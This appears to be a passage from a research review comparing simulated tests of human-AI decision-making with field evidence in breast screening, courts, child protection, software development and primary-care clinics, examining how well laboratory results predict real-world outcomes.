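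Some researchers use language models to simulate every participant in a study. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published experiment into a program and runs it with language models, so that researchers can find problems in the procedure before they recruit anyone. Liu and colleagues say that these simulated participants do not replace human evidence for claims about people. Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) simulate every member of a team in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, because real teams are hard to access and expensive to study.

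### Better simulators

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it a worse simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and become frustrated after errors, and tested it on 50 tasks. It became less polite, as intended, but far too uncertain. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

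Training a simulator on real conversations seems more promising. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small AI assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model trained further on messages people had sent to chatbots. In the final test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

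The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The one trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1%. Using a larger model improved the simulator based on real messages but not the role-playing one. As in the cooking game, practice with an unrealistic partner produced skills that did not carry over to people.

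These results concern training, and a simulator that is useful for training may not predict test scores accurately. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that simulators trained on real conversations make assistants look considerably worse, and treats this as a sign of realism. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, including one trained on real chats, and suspected that agents did badly with them because the simulators could not follow complicated instructions. One simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

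Training also requires records of people using a similar system. Public collections of chatbot conversations contain many requests for help with writing, but they don't show how a nurse responds to the fortieth alert of a shift. A hospital could get such records from its own logs, but only after its nurses had started using a warning system.

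## Breast screening: test scores against clinical results

Breast screening programmes already keep the kind of records needed to check a simulated test against clinical results. The people who read mammograms in test sets also read thousands in the clinic, so researchers can compare each reader's scores in the two settings. Programmes also archive the images, so a radiologist can read the same mammogram once for a patient and again for a study. The decision is nearly the same both times, either to recall the woman for further tests or to invite her back at the next routine round. Within a year or two, cancer registries also record many of the cancers that readers missed.

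Most of these comparisons use sensitivity in the medical sense (the share of women with cancer whom a reader recalls) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall).

### Ranking individual readers

In an early study in 2000, Rutter and Taplin compared the test scores and clinical results of 27 radiologists in the United States, using a test set of 113 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) report the study's results in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*. Radiologists with higher specificity in the test also tended to have higher specificity in the clinic, with a correlation of 0.41. For sensitivity, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.27 to 0.59, so the data could not establish any relation.

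Soh, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings*, found almost the reverse. They compared 20 radiologists' results on 60 test mammograms with two years of their clinical records. Radiologists who located more of the cancers in the test had higher sensitivity in the clinic (a correlation of 0.57), but test specificity had no significant relation to any clinical measure. The 0.57 is probably too high. With only 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, which is also the smallest correlation the abstract lists. The researchers tested many pairs of measures, so some of the correlations that reached significance probably did so by chance.

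Miglioretti and colleagues tested more readers, randomly assigning each of 83 radiologists to one of four sets of 109 mammograms. Two years later, 48 of them read a fifth set. Across all sets, the rank correlation between test and clinical performance was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and either could be due to chance.

The largest comparison comes from England, where readers take part in a scheme called PERFORMS. The organisers send out sets of 60 difficult cases, about a third of them cancers, and flag readers who score far below the rest. *The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* compares the scores of 452 readers with their screening records over three years. Just over half of the readers were radiologists, and most of the others were radiographers with special training. The correlation was 0.18 for readers' cancer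 detection rate and 0.15 for the rate at which they recalled women.

| Comparison | Readers | Finding cancers | Not recalling healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutter and Taplin | 27 | Not established | 0.41 |
| Soh and colleagues | 20 | 0.57 | Not established |
| Miglioretti and colleagues | 83 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| PERFORMS comparison | 452 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the final column compares recall rates for all women, because specificity takes years to establish in the clinic.

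The two largest comparisons give the lowest figures and agree closely, so they are probably nearest the truth. A correlation of 0.18 explains only 3% of the variation between readers, although the PERFORMS researchers describe their correlations as strong. If test scores and clinical results both follow bell curves, the reader with the better test score in a random pair would also have the better clinical record about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

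The correlation is weak partly because the clinical records are noisy. An English reader who interpreted 4,500 mammograms in three years, the minimum for inclusion, would find about 35 cancers. At that volume, chance alone would give equally good readers detection rates with a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000 women. The actual standard deviation was 1.55. Correcting for that much noise would raise the correlation from 0.18 to about 0.34, but the right correction is probably smaller because many readers will have interpreted more than the minimum. Even a correlation of 0.34 would leave most of the differences between readers unexplained.

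A test can still help identify a group with problems. The 56 readers whom PERFORMS flagged at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the clinic, and the others found 7.9. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and over a national programme it could add up to many cancers. The true difference might be larger, because nearly a fifth of readers refused to let the researchers use their data, and weak readers may have had more reason to refuse. But judging by the spread of the results, about a third of the flagged readers found more cancers than the average unflagged reader. A programme could reasonably offer flagged readers more training, but it shouldn't stop someone from working because of the score alone.

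Some test sets might rank readers better than others. In the study by Miglioretti and colleagues, the correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46 in the sets with 15 cancers that were hard to see, and was close to zero in the sets with 30 cancers. For these figures, the researchers scored the test against an expert panel's judgement of which women needed recall. They argue, plausibly, that obvious cancers do little to separate good readers from weak ones. They are less sure why fewer cancers should help, since a score based on 30 cancers is less noisy than one based on 15 and should therefore correlate better. The pattern may be due to the small number of radiologists who read each set. Each of the five sets had 11 to 20 radiologists in this analysis, and the correlation for sensitivity in women with cancer ranged from −0.51 to 0.44 across the sets.

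All four comparisons concern how well people read mammograms, not how well they use AI. Ranking readers by how often they catch an AI's mistakes would probably be harder, because there are few cancers to begin with and an AI misses only a fraction of them.

### The clinic against the laboratory

To compare average scores, two research teams had radiologists re-read mammograms that they had already read for patients. The results point in opposite directions.

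The nine experienced radiologists studied by Gur and colleagues performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (*p* = 0.035). They also differed less from one another in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found signs that readers did better in the test. They tested ten expert readers in New South Wales, each on 200 mammograms from the reader's own past work. Overall scores were higher in the test than in the clinic, apparently because readers found more of the cancers, though this rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Specificity barely changed. Their preliminary results from five readers, in *Test set readings predict clinical performance to a limited extent* (2013), had shown an average increase in sensitivity of 38%.

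Much of that increase probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had found in the clinic and ten they had missed, although some readers had not missed enough. This fixes clinical sensitivity at about 50% in this set of cases, far below what the same readers would achieve over all their patients. If a reader then finds nine of the ten cancers they found before and four of the ten they missed, their sensitivity rises to 65%, even if they are no better or more careful than before. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases selected because something went unusually badly usually go better the next time.

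The specificity results fit this explanation. The sets contained about 20 false alarms among 180 healthy women, or 11%. That is not far above normal, since Australian standards limit recalls to 10% of women at their first screening and 5% later. The researchers had selected far fewer errors among healthy women, so specificity had less room to improve.

Soh and colleagues checked whether a second reading changes the result. Five other experts read one of the sets twice in the laboratory, and their median sensitivity was 70% both times. This makes it unlikely that people improve just by seeing the images again. However, the check does not test for regression to the mean, because nobody had chosen the cases based on those five readers' mistakes.

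The selection of cases can also make clinical performance look better. If the radiologist found nearly all the cancers in a set at the time, clinical sensitivity for that set is near 100%, and laboratory sensitivity can hardly be higher. This kind of selection could have contributed to the result of Gur and colleagues. Soh and colleagues suggest another reason, that those radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. If so, the study compared human-AI teams in the clinic with people alone in the laboratory.

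Missing earlier images are a less convincing explanation. Radiologists in the clinic usually compare a mammogram with the woman's previous one, which some test sets leave out. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that most studies find earlier images reduce false alarms but do not affect how many cancers readers find. The review *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists’ observer performance?* reports no difference in overall accuracy in four of five studies. Leaving the images out could therefore make readers look worse in a laboratory, mainly by adding false alarms. It can't explain why readers in New South Wales found more cancers in the test, because they also did so when they had the earlier images.

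Soh and colleagues concluded that test sets reflect clinical reporting reasonably well, but the measure they used makes the agreement look better than it was. They calculated Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, and found values of 0.72 and 0.73 when readers had the earlier images. For two sets of readings, however, *W* is 0.5 when the readings are unrelated, and converts to an ordinary rank correlation as follows:

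rank correlation = 2 × *W* − 1

A *W* of 0.73 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.46. The experts who read one set twice under identical conditions reached a *W* of 0.77, or a correlation of 0.54. So readers agreed with their own clinical decisions almost as well as experts agreed with themselves, but neither group agreed closely.

Miglioretti and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the effect of case selection. They compared the radiologists' test results with their ordinary clinical work and with the original clinical readings of the test mammograms. Other radiologists had made most of those original readings.

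| | All clinical work | Test sets | Same mammograms in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% | 72–83% | 73–83% |
| Specificity | 91% | 62–69% | 47–62% |

Radiologists scored much lower in tests than in clinical work (first two columns), and the third column suggests that this was because the test sets were harder. On the same images, sensitivity was about equal in the two settings, and specificity was higher in the test. Clinical readers had recalled between 38% and 53% of the healthy women in these sets, compared with 9% of healthy women in general, so the sets contained a far higher share of misleading images than ordinary work does.

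These results do not rule out an effect of the laboratory itself, and Evans and colleagues did find fewer missed cancers there. But a difference between test and clinical scores is hard to interpret unless both come from the same images and the researchers chose those images without looking at the results of the clinical reading.

### Comparing two ways of imaging

Hospitals often want to know whether a new method is better than an old one, which requires only relative validity. *The Reproducibility of Changes in Diagnostic Figures of Merit* examines relative validity in 20 studies of breast imaging, some in laboratories and some in clinics. The studies compared digital mammography with film, mammography with and without ultrasound, and digital mammography with and without tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays.

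For each study, the researchers divided the result with the new method by the result with the old one. If a method raised sensitivity from 80% to 88%, the ratio would be 1.1. They then tested whether laboratory and clinical studies could share the same underlying ratio. A low probability in the table means that the laboratory and clinical ratios differed by more than chance would explain.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Area under the ROC curve |
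|---|---|---|---|
| Digital or film | 0.17 | Under 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| With or without ultrasound | 0.003 | Under 0.0001 | 0.39 |
| With or without tomosynthesis | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 | 0.87 |

Changes in the false-positive rate did not carry over from one study to another for any of the three methods, and changes in sensitivity did not for two of them. Changes in the area under the curve carried over better, although the result for digital mammography is borderline. This pattern would fit if the laboratory setting mainly changes people's threshold for recalling a woman.

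The finding is useful but gives a hospital only limited reassurance. Studies can appear to agree because they are too imprecise to show a difference. None of the clinical studies of tomosynthesis reported the area under the curve, so those values are estimates. If a laboratory study shows a larger area, the new method probably does help readers tell cancer from healthy tissue, but the hospital won't know whether it will find more cancers, have fewer false alarms or both.

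### The first generation of computer assistance

Computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, was an early form of human-AI teamwork in routine practice. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998, after research in which the software marked many cancers that radiologists had missed. That research tested the software's marks more than how radiologists would respond to them.

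A later reader study did examine the radiologists' decisions. Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes how Stephen Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software, in sessions six months apart. Two-thirds of the women developed cancer within two years of the mammogram. Taplin said the results showed the technology was hard to ignore, and raised the question of whether it could do harm.

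Two large studies then examined the software in clinical use. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) used records from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it.

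| Clinical study | Sensitivity without | Sensitivity with | Specificity without | Specificity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, seven facilities | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In the earlier study, the drop in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The increase in sensitivity could have been due to chance. Lehman and colleagues found no benefit on any measure. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software, and those who worked both ways had lower sensitivity when they used it.

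Neither study was randomised, so facilities with the software may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Fenton and colleagues also observed radiologists soon after the software arrived, when they may still have been learning which marks to dismiss. This is less of a problem for the later study, which covered 2003 to 2009. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the software helped much in practice.

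Testing the marks alone could not have predicted this, because it could not show how radiologists would respond when nearly every mark was false. Taplin's reader study used an unrealistic mix of cases, but it recorded how people responded to the marks and gave a warning before the clinical results came in.

### A modern system in a reader study and a trial

Current AI systems for mammography are much better than that software, and one of them has been tested in both a reader study and a very large trial. In *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (2019), Rodríguez-Ruiz, Krupinski and colleagues had 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms, 100 of them showing cancer, with and without a system called Transpara. The Swedish MASAI trial used a later version of Transpara in ordinary screening.

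Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
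| Reader study: sensitivity | 83% | 86% |
| Reader study: specificity | 77% | 79% |
| Trial: sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Trial: specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reader study correctly indicated that sensitivity would rise. The gain was 3 percentage points in the reader study and 6.7 in the trial, but the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 13 points, so the two results are compatible. At the reader study's specificity, radiologists would have recalled more than a fifth of healthy women, but in the trial they recalled 1.5%. The results are therefore consistent with relative validity for sensitivity and with a clear failure of absolute validity for specificity.

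The trial also measured interval cancers, which a reader study cannot do. These are cancers that screening failed to detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

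The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the fall in interval cancers because of how the trial calculates sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, calculated from the published figures. AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed within the two years. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they started, which gives some reason to think the extra detections matter. Longer follow-up is needed to show how much they benefit patients.

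The two studies also tested different human-AI teams, so their agreement is less direct than it looks. In the reader study, one radiologist read each mammogram with or without AI. In the trial, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, the AI marked suspicious findings and also gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

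Those two changes could easily have worked against each other. Marks and risk scores may help a radiologist find more cancers, but a second radiologist catches some that the first one misses, and many women in the AI group did not have a second reading. The reader study did not measure that loss. It could have been right about the effect of the marks and still failed to predict the trial's result if the AI had given low scores to too many women with cancer. To test the arrangement that Swedish hospitals used, researchers would have needed to let the AI assign each mammogram to one reader or two, then compare the final decisions with those of two radiologists working without it.

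## Courts, child protection, software and clinics: tests against field results

Outside breast screening, researchers have rarely measured the same people doing the same task with the same AI both in a test and at work. The closest comparisons are between a simulated test and a separate field study of a similar task. The two studies usually also differ in their people, tool, task or outcome, so differences in their results may have causes other than the simulation.

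### Courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial and whether to demand money as security. Some courts show the judge a risk score, computed mainly from the person's criminal record and age. In 2019, Green and Chen ran online experiments in which lay people used such scores. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the wider evidence at that time showed that people who saw a machine's prediction sometimes did better than people who didn't. They still did worse than the machine alone, and could use the prediction in ways that widened racial disparities.

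Simulations that left out human decision-makers predicted larger benefits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites one by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm decided who stayed in jail before trial. It suggested that crime could fall by up to 24% with no increase in the jail population.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from the first randomised trial of risk scores in a working court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment score for every case, but gave the judge a printout of it only if the case number was even. The printout also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

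The table covers 1,891 cases. Its last row comes from a later analysis by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Defendant missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Defendant committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

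The score had a small influence on which defendants had to pay cash bail, but almost none on how many. The trial also shows why the share of recommendations a judge follows is a poor measure of reliance. The judge imposed cash bail in 52% of cases where the printout recommended it and in 43% of cases where staff withheld the same recommendation, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

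It is harder to find out whether the decisions improved. Suppose a decision is wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or demands cash from someone who would have returned without paying. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly. But the error rate can be written as:

error rate = *M* + (*W* − *R*)

*M* is the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and miss court, *R* is the share who get one and return, and *W* is the share who would return if they got one. *W* is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. *M* − *R* was −28.5% without the score and −27.7% with it. The score therefore raised the error rate by about 0.8 percentage points, plus or minus about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change.

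They also found that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mostly by demanding cash from too many people. In the experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, by contrast, the machine did better than the people. One likely reason for the difference is that the judge had information the software lacked. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. A lay participant who sees only a summary of the criminal record has much less to add.

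The reversal may be partly due to the scoring, because this error rate gives equal weight to an unnecessary demand for cash and a missed court date. A county more concerned about missed dates might prefer the stricter recommendations. The trial's results may also be specific to one judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which uses data from the trial to simulate how a trial's design can change the measured effect, notes that the original analysis covered only one.

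The evidence from Virginia covers many judges and several years, though it concerns sentencing rather than pretrial release. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies and to recommend alternatives to prison or jail for those with low scores. Judges followed that recommendation in 44% of cases. Stevenson and Doleac measured the recommendation's effect by comparing otherwise very similar defendants just above and below the cutoff. Those who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

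Even so, the scores did not reduce the overall use of prison and jail. Judges seem to have become stricter with defendants who did not get the recommendation. Reoffending did not fall either, and the main estimate was an increase of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years.

Part of the explanation is that judges weren't only trying to predict crime. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added 9. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they often spared young defendants with high scores. If they had followed every recommendation, the likelihood of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. In an experiment that scores people on how well they predict rearrest, this leniency would count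 as a mistake.

Judges also have careers to protect, unlike online participants. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges some protection from public anger if the person reoffended, as several judges had suggested to them in interviews.

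Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as judges in Kentucky did. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that the judges did not find the scores useful. Research on complacency might have led a court to expect the opposite, with judges relying on the scores more and verifying them less. A one-session experiment cannot show either trend.

The experiments suggested that risk scores could widen racial disparities, and the field results partly support this. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. In Dane County, the score had little effect on racial differences.

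### Child protection

Laboratory research supports two conflicting predictions about how people treat a wrong risk score. Automation bias would lead them to follow it, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, would lead them to ignore even the algorithm's good scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where people could in principle work out the right answer, such as flying, medical diagnosis and finding faults in control systems, and aversion in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or students' grades.

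Child protection hotline workers have to make a forecast, but they also hear detailed evidence about the child, so it was unclear which tendency would be stronger. None of these laboratory tasks closely resembles their work.

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its call workers a score from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or that someone would report the family again. The worker then decided whether the county should investigate. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the software marked an investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

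The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had shown incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with recalculated ones. Creating such errors deliberately would have been unethical.

The workers did use the software. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among reports that would have been mandatory on the recalculated score, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not follow the scores blindly, however:

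| What the worker saw | Accuracy of the score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory investigation | All cases | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |

If the workers had relied only on the score, they would have investigated the same share of reports in each of the first two rows. Their choices also seem to have been good. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in the first row, but only 15% in the second.

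The workers could do this because they heard the call itself, which the software did not use, and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct when the software was reading zeros. They also had time to check, and they had learned the job before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job with a score already on the screen would do as well.

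The workers also saw no explanation of the score. With a list of the facts used to calculate it, they might have noticed the fault, but they might also have decided that they did not need to open the records.

The workers may not have noticed the software's errors, so it is slightly misleading to say that they caught them. A worker who hears an alarming call and finds a long history of neglect will probably want an investigation whatever the score is. Workers were also better at making up for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they were not clearly less likely to investigate after an inflated score than after a correct one. They still investigated 57% of the reports that the software had marked mandatory by mistake. Some of those would have led to an investigation anyway, but the study cannot show how many.

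A simulated test could easily have missed the workers' main strength. If researchers had given participants only the score and a written summary based on the same faulty data, participants could not have spotted a score that was too low, and the test would have overstated over-reliance. The Ohio State experiment had a similar limitation because nurses could not look at the patient.

The laboratory research was more useful as a guide to causes. It found that time pressure and complex tasks increase automation bias, while having to answer to other people reduces it. The hotline workers had time to check and supervisors to answer to, but the study looked back at past decisions, so it couldn't test whether either factor made a difference.

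### Software

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The participants had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as possible. Copilot reduced the time they needed by 56%, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

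Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 open-source software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to complete in their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still wrongly believed that it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

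| | Copilot experiment | METR trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | Programmers new to the code | Developers with an average of five years on the project |
| Tool | Copilot's code suggestions | Mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 |
| Task | One small program | Repairs and new features in projects averaging 1.1 million lines |
| Finished when | The code passed tests that participants could see | The developer had dealt with a colleague's review |
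| Time with AI | 56% less | 19% more |

The setting is the more likely cause of this difference. Better AI cannot explain it, because the trial that found a slowdown used the newer and more capable tools. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had.

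A small web server avoids most of these difficulties because there is no old code to understand and the AI has probably seen many similar programs in its training data. But the study had only 16 developers, so the evidence for any single explanation is weak. Developers using the newer tools also worked differently, spending time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking long pieces of code, so the tool as well as the setting may have contributed to the slowdown.

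The Copilot result was also unusually large for a test with a set task. Becker and colleagues cite another such test, by Paradis and colleagues, in which AI reduced the time taken by 21%. A company that averaged several of these tests would have expected a smaller benefit, but it would still have been wrong about these developers, because AI slowed them down.

The METR trial also differed somewhat from ordinary work. The researchers paid the developers $150 an hour, recorded their screens and asked them to split up tasks longer than two hours. Some developers said the experiment led them to use AI too much, but they slowed down about as much as the others.

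All of these tools are now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer ones, including AI agents that can carry out a programming task with little supervision. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
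| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The ten returning developers provide the best available way to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of the setting, because they were the same people doing similar work. At first they took about 1.19 times as long with AI as they did without it. When they returned, they took about 0.82 times as long, a 31% improvement. This suggests that better tools, and more practice with them, can overcome the disadvantages of a large and familiar project. But those who returned were not a random sample of the original 16. The new developers also gained less, even though some of them worked on smaller and less mature projects, where AI should help more.

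METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks were mostly of that kind, the true saving was larger than the trial found.

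Asking developers directly is easier but may be no more accurate. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. These two results are not directly comparable, because they come from different people and one measures value while the other measures speed. Still, METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

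As more developers refuse to work without AI, comparison groups for field trials become harder to find. One option METR is considering is to give developers a fixed task again. If it does, a simulated test may be the only practical way to compare work with and without AI, although the Copilot experiment shows how much the result of such a test could depend on the task.

### Clinics

GPT-4 helped physicians in a vignette trial on managing patients but did not clearly help them in one on diagnosis. The diagnostic trial (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) also tested GPT-4 alone. Its median score was 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who had access to it.

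The physicians with GPT-4 therefore got little benefit from it, even though it could do better than they did. They may have rejected good answers, or their own prompts may not have produced them, since the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. The 92% figure also comes from only six cases, each run three times. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in those cases, so GPT-4 did not have to question a patient.

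The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the patient's electronic record during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician may read, and red for a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

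The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians looked for errors in the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer per 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (one fewer per 14 visits) than those without it. These figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error. These clinicians probably had more room for improvement than the American physicians in the vignette trials.

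The design of the tool also mattered. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, but they did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The later version ran automatically, and its effect grew after Penda began to encourage its use. The vignette trials tested a chatbot that physicians had to consult, which is closer to the earlier version that Penda abandoned.

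But the reviewers judged the written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore reflect better note-taking. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

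In a randomised trial in the same network, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the group without it.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The unadjusted odds were higher with AI because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients were in the AI group and only 24 in the other. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted comparison establishes a difference. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely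 but a small one is possible.

Experts again preferred the AI group's records. The odds that they would judge the care appropriate were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in several specific decisions, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or started treatment for high blood pressure. This fits the suspicion that the tool improved the notes more than the care, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

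The trial also provides unusually good evidence on reliance, and it shows that the main problem was under-reliance. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of those cases involved neutral or bad advice, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice.

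Two tests had pointed to the same problem. In the diagnostic vignette trial, physicians gained little from a model that did better alone, and in the chatbot study, members of the public failed to use the chatbot's correct suggestions. The type of error seems to have carried over from the tests to the clinics, even though the clinicians, the tool and the patients were very different. The size of the benefit is much harder to compare, because a diagnostic reasoning score, an error in a patient's record and a failed treatment are different outcomes.

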